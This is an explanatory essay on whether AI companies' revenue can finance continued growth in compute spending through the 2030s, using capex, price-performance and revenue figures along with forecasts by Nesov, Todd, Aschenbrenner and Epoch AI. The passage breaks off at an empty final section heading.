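# Whether AI revenues can finance continued compute scaling through the 2030s

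## The question and the terms it needs

Companies train and run today's artificial intelligence (AI) on specialized chips, housed in data centers that can each hold hundreds of thousands. *Compute* is the computing power those chips supply. Engineers measure the compute a job needs in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the capacity of a chip or data center in operations per second. AI developers have used several times more compute each year since about 2020, a trend called *compute scaling*. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Spending cannot keep multiplying from that level for long unless AI earns far more than it does now. The question is whether it will earn enough to keep compute growing quickly through the 2030s.

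### Why compute matters, and whose compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text or solves problems well. With more compute, developers can train a model that has more numbers, on more text and with more practice at solving problems. They can also let the trained model work longer on each question. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance.

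That record mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better methods, which improved over the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to separate the two in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. They compared each model's compute with its *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor across about four orders of magnitude, though the gains tapered somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right for a sample of two families.

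Compute can mean the size of one training run, the capacity available to one company, or the capacity of the whole world, and the three grow at different rates. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. A model's final training run is a small part of the compute its developer uses. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million to the final runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research. A company's total compute can grow even when its newest model takes less compute to train than an earlier one. Epoch AI has pointed out that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5.

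Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million, or 10–15% of the chips then in operation. A leading developer can therefore increase its compute faster than the world's total for a while by taking a larger share. If the top two developers hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

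### Spending times price-performance

The compute that a company buys in a year equals the dollars it spends multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. The second quantity is *price-performance*. It follows that the yearly growth factors multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If a company spends $10 billion on chips this year and $30 billion next year, while price-performance improves 1.4 times, it buys 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much compute next year. If its spending instead grows only as fast as an economy expanding by 5% a year, its compute purchases grow 1.05 × 1.4 = 1.47 times a year. Annual purchases rise tenfold in about 19 months at the first rate and in six years at the second.

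Real figures fit the identity fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of frontier training runs is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. At the company level, Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing by a factor of 3 a year. The best simple proxy for worldwide compute spending is the capital spending of the *cloud giants* (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which build most of the data centers). It has grown by about 70% a year.

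| | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Product | Estimated growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 3.5× | 1.49× | 5.2× | 5× |
| OpenAI's total compute | 3× | 1.49× | 4.5× | about 4× |
| AI chips sold worldwide | 1.7× | 1.49× | 2.5× | 2.5× |

The identity is true by definition, so the agreement is a check on the estimates, which come from somewhat different periods. The rows show that increased spending accounts for most of the growth in compute at every scale, and that spending has grown far faster at the leading developers than across the industry.

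Price-performance is the steadier factor over several years, but it improves unevenly from year to year. Epoch AI calculates the 1.49 from chip sales between 2023 and 2025, adjusted for inflation, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI elsewhere uses about 1.3 for the longer historical record, and 1.4 is a fair round number between the two. These estimates cover only the chips, not the servers and buildings, and they use the chips' specified peak performance. Useful output can rise faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a recent year in which compute grew 2.6 times.

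The identity describes the compute bought in a year, whereas the stock is all the compute bought so far that is still running. A company that owns 30 units of compute and buys 10 more enlarges its stock by a third, even if it also bought 10 the year before. If spending levelled off, the stock would keep growing for years, though more slowly, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall".

### The money terms

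*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Free cash flow* is the cash left from a company's operations after its capex. A company can be profitable and still have negative free cash flow, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its useful life while the company pays for it upfront. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of $26.2 billion but spent $51.4 billion on capex. That was 121% of the cash from its operations, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

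Two measures of revenue are in common use, and they differ greatly for a fast-growing company. *Recognized revenue* is what a company has booked in a period under accounting rules. A *run rate* scales recent revenue, often one month's, up to a full year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted in Willison (2026).

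Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Its recognized revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of that year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and another $17 billion in the third quarter. That is about $33 billion in nine months, half the run rate it had reached in the seventh. Both figures are correct, because the run rate reflects the pace of sales in that month and predicts a year's revenue only if sales stay flat. Comparing run rates between companies requires more care. Axios compared Anthropic's with OpenAI's $40 billion but warned that the two companies may not measure revenue in the same way.

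*Partial automation* means that AI does some of the tasks in many jobs while people do the rest. For example, a programmer might hand the coding to an agent but still do the design and attend the meetings. AI companies can sell partial automation years before any system can replace a whole worker, and the optimistic case for the 2030s depends on how much revenue those sales can generate.

### Three meanings of "finance"

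The claim that revenue can finance scaling may mean that current income covers the spending, that future income will repay the spending with a return, or only that investors believe it will and so supply the money. People on both sides of the debate shift between these meanings, and an invented company shows how much they can differ.

Suppose Halden, an AI company, has revenue of $10 billion a year and costs of $4 billion before any new chips. It wants a $15 billion data center whose equipment will last five years. Its $6 billion surplus does not cover the price, so in the first sense its revenue cannot finance the project. If lenders provide the money at 10% a year, Halden owes about $4 billion a year for five years. This yearly payment, which returns the investment with interest over the life of the asset, is the *capital charge*. If the data center brings in $5 billion a year after running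 costs, Halden can repay the lenders out of that future income and keep about $1 billion a year.

Now suppose the lenders believe the same forecast and the data center is built, but a rival cuts its prices and the center clears only $2 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $10 billion, less than the purchase price even before interest. The investors were wrong, but the chips exist and the world's compute grew on schedule. The opposite failure is just as possible. Lenders alarmed by losses elsewhere could refuse to fund a project that would have cleared $5 billion a year, and it would never be built. Halden could also spend its own $6 billion surplus on chips that never earn anything, which would be a bad investment even though current income covered it in full.

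Over the next year or two, the growth of compute depends mostly on whether investors expect a return, since chips get built when the money arrives. Over a decade, the investments have to actually earn that return, because lenders who keep losing money stop lending. It can take a long time to find out whether they will. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a company has to commit the money well before it knows what customers will pay.

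Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 illustrate all three meanings. Its revenue of $17 billion covered its spending on compute and infrastructure, which was nearly $10 billion by You's estimate, but not all of its operating expenses. Those came to $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation program, and left an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

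Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, with about $448 billion of it falling before the end of 2030. These commitments depend on future income. In a filing quoted in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the company acknowledges that meeting its obligations requires "significant" revenue growth and that much of its revenue does not rest on long-term contracts. For now, Anthropic relies on investors' belief that this income will come. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but its operations generated only $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so nearly all of that money came from investors.

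### What the answer changes in forecasts of AI

If compute drives AI progress, a limit on spending is also a limit on progress, and Whitfill and colleagues work out how tight a limit. Write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, and A for the efficiency of the algorithms, so that A × C is the effective compute behind a model. The first assumption is that the time horizon depends on effective compute alone:

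Y = F(A × C)

The second is that better algorithms come from experiments, which themselves use compute, E, and that further improvements may get harder to find as A rises:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Under the second equation, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Given this, and if the shares of compute for training and experiments are fixed, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

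Time horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. If compute growth fell from 4.2 times a year to 1.47, as in the earlier example, they would double about every 26 months under the model. The paper's own scenario uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In that scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

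The weak point is the assumption that only experiments, never researchers, limit the pace of algorithmic progress. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates with little new hardware. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) considers this unlikely, giving about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months within a decade, without much more compute. The financing question matters less to anyone who puts the chance higher, at least if the acceleration comes before the money runs short.

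This is why the years around 2030 matter so much in AI forecasting. If spending on compute must stop multiplying around then, AI either becomes transformative first, by automating enough research or ordinary work to change how fast the economy grows, or advances much more slowly afterwards. A forecaster who accepts such a limit should put more probability on transformative AI arriving in the next few years or the distant future, and less on the mid-2030s. If revenue can finance scaling through that decade, arrival in the mid-2030s remains plausible.

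Forecasters divide into roughly two camps. One expects income from partial automation to pay for rapid compute growth well into the 2030s. The other expects compute growth to fall sharply around 2030. Epoch AI leans toward this second view, though it allows that AI might transform the economy first. Forecasters within each camp disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Some who foresee a slowdown expect it to arrive first, while Erdil, who expected revenue growth to slow, put the median date for full automation of remote work about 20 years away.

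## The investment ceiling: when spending on compute can no longer grow as it has

The *investment ceiling* is the level at which spending on AI compute can no longer grow much faster than the economy or the revenue that funds it. Companies at the ceiling might still spend more than a trillion dollars a year, but they could not keep doubling that amount. Growth in the compute they buy would then come mostly from getting more compute per dollar.

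The size of the economy sets a firm limit on spending on AI chips and data centers, which is now almost 1% of world output. If this spending grew 70% a year while output grew 5%, it would pass 10% of output in about five years and all of it in about ten. Spending growth therefore has to slow by the mid-2030s at the latest, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Revenue sets a looser limit that may take effect much earlier. Investors can spend ahead of revenue for a while, and the ceiling rises if revenue grows quickly. Any estimate of the ceiling in dollars therefore depends on a forecast of AI revenue.

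The supply of chip factories, power stations and building crews also limits how much compute companies can install, whatever their budgets. Prices help distinguish these physical limits from financial ones. When chips or power are short, extra spending mostly raises prices, and even companies with plenty of cash miss their building targets. If money is short instead, suppliers have spare capacity, prices fall and customers cancel orders. A chip shortage can also make companies reach the investment ceiling sooner, because each dollar buys less compute.

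In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether physical limits would allow training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. It considered power, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed set by unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that training runs of 2×10²⁹ operations, about 400 times the compute behind Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030, though this does not show that anyone would pay for them.

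### Nesov's calculation

In a forum post, *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov tried to work out when spending on compute can no longer grow as it has by tracking the cost of successive training systems. A training system here means all the chips a developer can use for one training run, along with their servers, networking and buildings.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost | Compute of a training run |
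|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2×10¹⁸ | – | 2×10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | 1×10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3×10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | 1.1×10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4×10²⁷ |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5×10²² | $140 billion | 5×10²⁸ |
| 2030 | projected | – | $770 billion | – |

Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or by a factor of 3.55 each year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs grows faster, about fivefold a year, partly because developers also lengthen their runs. Nesov assumes that each run lasts three and a half months and uses 40% of the chips' peak speed.

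A 2024 system cost about $45,000 per H100. A 2026 system costs about $55,000 per Blackwell chip, but each Blackwell chip does 2.5 times as much work as an H100. Price-performance therefore improved by a factor of 1.42 a year, while the cost of a whole system rose by a factor of 2.35 a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.3, the annual growth factor in computing power for the systems in the table between 2024 and 2026. The 3.55 figure is higher because it includes the faster growth of the previous two years.

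At 2.35 times a year, a system that costs $25 billion in 2026 has a successor costing about $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and thought that the 2030 one probably could not happen unless AI had become much more capable by then. If spending on each new system stops rising at $140 billion, only price-performance is left to increase compute, at 1.4 times a year. From 2022 to 2028, the speed of training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would take

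ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

which puts it around 2050.

Six years of growth would therefore take more than 22 years, but that figure depends heavily on two inputs. The first is whether companies build the $770 billion system in 2030. If they did, the two extra years of fast growth would increase compute as much as seven and a half years at the slower rate. The second input, the growth rate after the ceiling, matters even more. The next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years if compute grew 1.55 times a year, and 11 years if it grew 2 times a year.

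The calculation also assumes that AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, an outcome Nesov does not particularly expect. Nesov bases the possible revenue on today's technology giants. A company that sells something mildly useful to everyone in the world can earn on the order of $100 billion a year, which cannot pay for trillion-dollar systems. At that revenue, Nesov thought a single AI company might settle at one $200 billion project every two years. If AI improves enough to do a good part of the world's work, the relevant market is instead some share of global wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars.

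Investors also have to believe that more compute will produce a better product. Nesov feared that human-written text would run short, because using the 2028 system most efficiently might require 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers might have to train on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times. A second 2,000-fold increase in compute would then improve models less than the first. Epoch AI's researchers were less worried, because developers can also train on images, video and AI-generated data.

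### Cheaper chips and growing budgets

Nvidia earns large profits on its chips, so a fixed budget could buy more compute if competition cut prices. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment under Nesov's post that most of Nvidia's margin might disappear by 2030, cutting the cost of data centers by 30–60%. Nesov replied that the saving could be at most about 62%. An H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the server, and his limit assumes that 90% of the server's price is profit that could be removed. With compute growing 1.4 times a year, that one-time gain is worth 2.8 years of growth out of 22.5. According to a later reply in the same discussion, Nvidia's margin is only about 25% of a data center's cost, so removing it would save less than a year.

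Such competition has begun. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Nvidia's chips still supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If margins fall before 2029, however, the $140 billion system of 2028 would hold more chips, and the slowdown after it would look sharper.

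Another commenter started from chip production instead of budgets. On this approach, the compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

compute = operations per second per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips in the run × training time

Through 2028, the commenter expected annual growth of 1.35 times in chip performance, 1.65 times in AI chip production and 1.5 times in the share of those chips used in a single training run. Together, these would increase training compute about 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. The share used in one run cannot rise forever, and AI chipmakers were still drawing on spare capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading chips. Once those gains ran out, the commenter expected production to grow 1.3 times a year and chip performance 1.2 times, for combined growth of about 1.56 times a year.

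Nesov accepted that this was plausible, because budgets would probably not stay flat for two decades. The largest construction projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion of capex a year. If the leading AI company of 2050 similarly spent three times $140 billion a year on capex, and put two years of it into one system, that system would cost $840 billion. Spending would then grow about 1.1 times a year, and 1.1 × 1.4 is about 1.55, so the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050. The agreement between the two methods is mild support at best, because both people chose their long-run rates by judgment during the same exchange. Both still expected growth to slow by a factor of about three.

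Price-performance may also improve more slowly. Another commenter pointed out that chipmakers fund research from sales, so if spending on chips levels off, their research budgets will too, and chips may stop improving at the old rate. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse but considered the long trend the best available guide, because it had continued through many changes in what drove it. If price-performance grew 1.2 times a year and the budget stayed flat, the 22 years would become 42.

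### Forecasts of when the money would run short

The writer Benjamin Todd reached a similar date in early 2025 by comparing the cost of each generation of models with what companies could afford. Todd expected someone to train a model on about 2×10²⁸ operations by 2028, roughly 1,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. The training run would cost around $10 billion and the chip cluster around $60 billion. Google, Microsoft and Meta could pay for that, as each earned $50–100 billion a year in profit. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than their annual profits and comparable to the Apollo program. The tenfold increase after that would cost trillions, which would require AI to be a top military priority or to earn trillions itself.

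Todd also pointed to physical limits. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips as it did in early 2025, but making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. OpenAI's staff had grown from about 300 to 3,000 since 2021, and research would slow because no industry can keep multiplying its researchers like that. Todd concluded that the drivers of progress would last until 2028 and perhaps 2032, and that growth in compute would most likely slow between those years. Todd gave roughly even odds on whether models would earn enough to pay for their successors before the successors became unaffordable.

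*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast far higher AI investment, at over $1 trillion a year by 2027. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* predicted that many trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centers and power before the end of the decade, and that US electricity production would have to grow by tens of percent. Aschenbrenner expected rapidly growing AI revenue to drive this spending and keep raising the investment ceiling.

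Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also projected that training compute would keep growing fourfold to fivefold a year through the end of the decade, reaching about 10²⁹ operations by 2030 on a cluster costing around $200 billion. It concluded that every technical obstacle up to that date could be overcome and that investment was the largest uncertainty. It gave three reasons to expect investment to continue. Companies' spending plans already matched the trend up to 2028. Chipmakers' share prices implied that AI would eventually generate more than $1 trillion a year, enough to support at least one more doubling in cluster size. And AI companies' revenue had been doubling or tripling each year, and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued.

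The spending plans are the strongest evidence of the three, but they don't cover 2029 or 2030. For those years, the forecast assumes that revenue will keep growing at the same pace, which people who expect a ceiling doubt. The report also cites an economic model in which one sufficiently large training run could automate all work, and the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than 10% of world output. The model supports heavy spending only for investors who already believe that such a run is within reach.

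Nesov's $770 billion and Epoch AI's $200 billion for 2030 are for systems of different sizes. A system that kept to Nesov's trend until 2030 could train a model with about 6×10²⁹ operations, six times as many as in Epoch AI's projection. At Nesov's prices, a system for 10²⁹ operations in 2030 would cost roughly $140 billion, so Epoch AI assumes somewhat higher prices. Todd's figures imply about $3 billion of chips and buildings for each 10²⁷ operations in 2028, and Nesov's imply $2.8 billion. The forecasters thus largely agree on what compute will cost but disagree about how much investors will pay for it, which depends mainly on revenue.

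### Spending and chip capacity by late 2026

The cloud giants spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The quarter's spending equaled 84% of their total for 2024. Their full-year forecasts rose considerably between January and July, then barely changed.

| Capex guidance for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
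|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) | over 640 |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's $5 billion cut is the only reduction in the table. The company attributed it to other firms delivering capacity late, so the cut does not reflect less willingness to invest.

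The companies have given no totals for 2027, but they have told investors to expect capex to "accelerate", to "increase significantly" or to be "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald considers a combined $1 trillion likely. The market research firm TrendForce tracks a wider group that adds Oracle and four Chinese companies. It expects the group's capex to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and a further 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027, as Telecompaper reported in *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had earlier forecast a 50% rise for 2027.

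Aschenbrenner's forecast of over $1 trillion a year by 2027 therefore looks right, and perhaps a little low. Capex overstates AI spending. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in third-quarter capex was for its cloud business, and not all of that was for AI. But Epoch AI's estimate, which covers only AI chips and data centers, was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Todd's point about annual profits has been a less reliable guide to where spending would stop. Amazon alone will spend $220 billion in 2026, and companies have turned to outside financing as their free cash flow has fallen.

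Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is growth of 3.3 times a year, the same rate as Nesov's projected training systems between 2024 and 2026. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and had cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, about twice what Nesov's figures imply for 2026. One site is weak evidence about prices, but if others cost as much, a given budget buys about half the compute Nesov expected, and growth in training systems would reach any fixed spending limit about a year earlier.

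Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This slowdown came too early to be the first sign of the investment ceiling. It happened around the start of 2024, when the rush for Nvidia's new H100 chips after ChatGPT's release gave way to steadier growth, and capex has more than doubled since then. Juniewicz and You also saw hints of a further slowdown after 2024, but these were not statistically significant. They may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet entered the company's reported sales in July 2026.

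The total stock of AI compute has grown faster than compute sales because it started small. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, whereas *AI in 2030* had projected 2.3-fold yearly growth. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will slow to that rate without any change in investors' behavior.

Most signs in late 2026 point to a shortage of equipment. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the scarce items in chipmaking in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors together. If investment had reached its ceiling, sellers would be looking for buyers, but buyers are still waiting for deliveries. The shortage does not prove that the investments will pay off,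 since investors can compete just as hard for chips in a bubble. It also makes the growth rates of 2026 a poor guide to where the ceiling is.

### Whether the ceiling has moved, and what reaching it would look like

The ceiling in dollars has risen since early 2025. Nesov found a $140 billion system for 2028 barely plausible when the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion of capex a year. Amazon now spends that much in less than eight months. By Nesov's rule of thumb that one training system can absorb two years of a company's capex, Amazon could spend $440 billion on one at its current budget. That is an upper bound, since Amazon must also build warehouses and serve many cloud customers. A $770 billion system in 2030 still looks very hard to finance, but it is no longer several times what the largest company could spend on one.

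If spending grows by a factor of 2.35 each year, it goes from $140 billion to $440 billion in 16 months. Even a threefold rise in the ceiling therefore delays Nesov's slowdown only from 2028 to 2029 or 2030, still well inside Todd's window. Exponential growth soon reaches a much higher ceiling, so forecasters who disagree greatly about budgets can still predict similar years.

The leading developers will probably have to slow their spending growth before the industry as a whole does. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual pace of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and You estimates that it is now quadrupling each year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year in late 2029, well above the roughly $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects nine of the world's largest cloud companies to invest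 in 2027. Total industry spending has more room to grow because it is rising more slowly and many companies share the cost.

Growth in total spending also seems likely to slow gradually. TrendForce forecasts that capex will grow 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, although the dollar increase is larger in 2027. If the cloud giants' capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, it will grow 35% to 39% that year. With price-performance improving 1.4 times a year, these forecasts imply that compute purchases will grow 1.9 to 2.2 times in 2027, compared with about 2.5 times now. Capex forecasts have mostly risen during 2026, so actual growth may be higher.

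Growth in the world's stock of compute would slow only gradually if spending suddenly stopped growing. If purchases of compute grew 2.5 times a year until the end of 2028 and spending then stayed flat, purchases would grow 1.4 times a year from then on. Assuming owners kept all their old chips running, the stock would still grow 1.84 times in 2029, 1.64 times in 2030 and 1.55 times in 2031, and only later approach 1.4. If spending instead fell by half in 2029 and stayed there, the stock would still grow about 1.4 times a year from the start, although a crash on that scale would bankrupt many companies.

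The largest training runs are less protected from a slowdown in spending, because each one depends on buying new systems. A developer could keep its runs growing for a while by linking several sites, training for longer or giving the run a bigger share of its chips. According to Epoch AI, a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute in 2025, so there is room to do this. After that, further growth depends on new spending. Greenblatt expected a further delay before users noticed a slowdown, since researchers take time to exploit the compute they already have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, Greenblatt thought AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

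Spending could fall sharply instead of slowing gradually. Nesov expected "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s" if AI failed to become transformative, with many AI companies going bankrupt or becoming irrelevant before spending grew again from a lower base. Companies commit to data centers far in advance, so they can build much more than their revenue supports and then have to cut back deeply. A gradual slowdown requires revenue to grow fast enough that investors never need to pull back.

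## AI revenue: how large it is and how fast it can keep growing

The newsletter Exponential View estimates that in June 2026 customers were paying for generative AI at a rate of about $175 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic earned roughly half of that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that every other specialist model developer was earning less than $1 billion a year at last report. Spending on AI chips and data centers is almost $1 trillion a year, roughly five times what customers pay. The cloud giants' other businesses and outside investors supply most of the difference, and how long they can do so depends on how quickly revenue grows.

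### What counts as AI revenue

Adding up the revenue of every company in the AI business would count the same money several times. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for software that reviews contracts. The software company pays $50 of this to an AI developer, the developer pays $30 to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $20 on chips. The four sellers report a total of $200 in revenue, although the law firm spent only $100. Exponential View's estimate removes this double counting.

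Cloud companies' AI revenue can also come from money they invested themselves. Amazon and Alphabet have invested billions in Anthropic, which spends some of it on their cloud services. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that this makes it hard to tell how much of that cloud demand would exist without the investment.

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud companies differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a sales cost. OpenAI books only the part that the cloud company passes on. On a $100 sale where the cloud company keeps $25, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $75. If half of Anthropic's sales were made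 on those terms, its revenue would be 12.5% lower by OpenAI's method. This is a serious problem for comparing the two companies but a small one for forecasting, because a company that doubles its revenue every nine months would make up the difference in less than two months.

Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its run rate can swing with holiday usage and may include sales to customers it later finds breaking its rules. Still, recent run rates agree well with booked revenue. Anthropic booked $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI booked $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Annualized, that totals $108 billion, close to the combined run rate of $105 billion that You and Bye reported mid-quarter.

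### The record since 2023

| | Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Growth since the row above, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | about 2.5× |

The figures up to August come from You and Bye. The last row is the sum of Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October and about $50 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI was near that level at the end of both September and November, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

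Companies normally grow more slowly as they get larger, but until August OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster. You and Bye attribute the burst of growth in 2026 to coding agents, which became good enough to sell widely around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar burst earlier. It made about $28 million in 2022, reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023 after launching ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024.

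Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 gives the best record of booked revenue. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. It then booked $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

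A shortage of compute may explain part of the slowdown. Nolan reports that in the third quarter Anthropic bought computing power on short-term contracts at much higher prices than in its long-term deals, as a company does when it has more demand than chips. But price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without those reductions, revenue would have grown about 52%. If Anthropic couldn't serve all its customers, it had little reason to cut prices unless it feared losing them to a rival.

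OpenAI's revenue has been less steady. It jumped nearly 50% in the third quarter and then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall to the weak reception of the company's newest model. Two flat months could easily be noise, but they fit the earlier pattern, in which revenue jumped when a new model could do something people wanted to buy.

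So far, demand for AI has come mostly from programming. The technology analyst Benedict Evans attributed the surge in demand in the spring of 2026 entirely to coding, at a time when technology companies were paying Anthropic $3–4 billion a month. Evans (2026) also collected signs that the bills surprised customers. Uber had already spent its entire AI budget for 2026, and its chief operating officer said that specific gains were not always easy to identify. Anthropic's customer base has since widened considerably. According to Ehsan, over 11,900 customers now pay it at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Most of them pay by usage, however, so they can cut their spending as fast as they raised it.

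### Erdil's forecast and Nvidia's revenue

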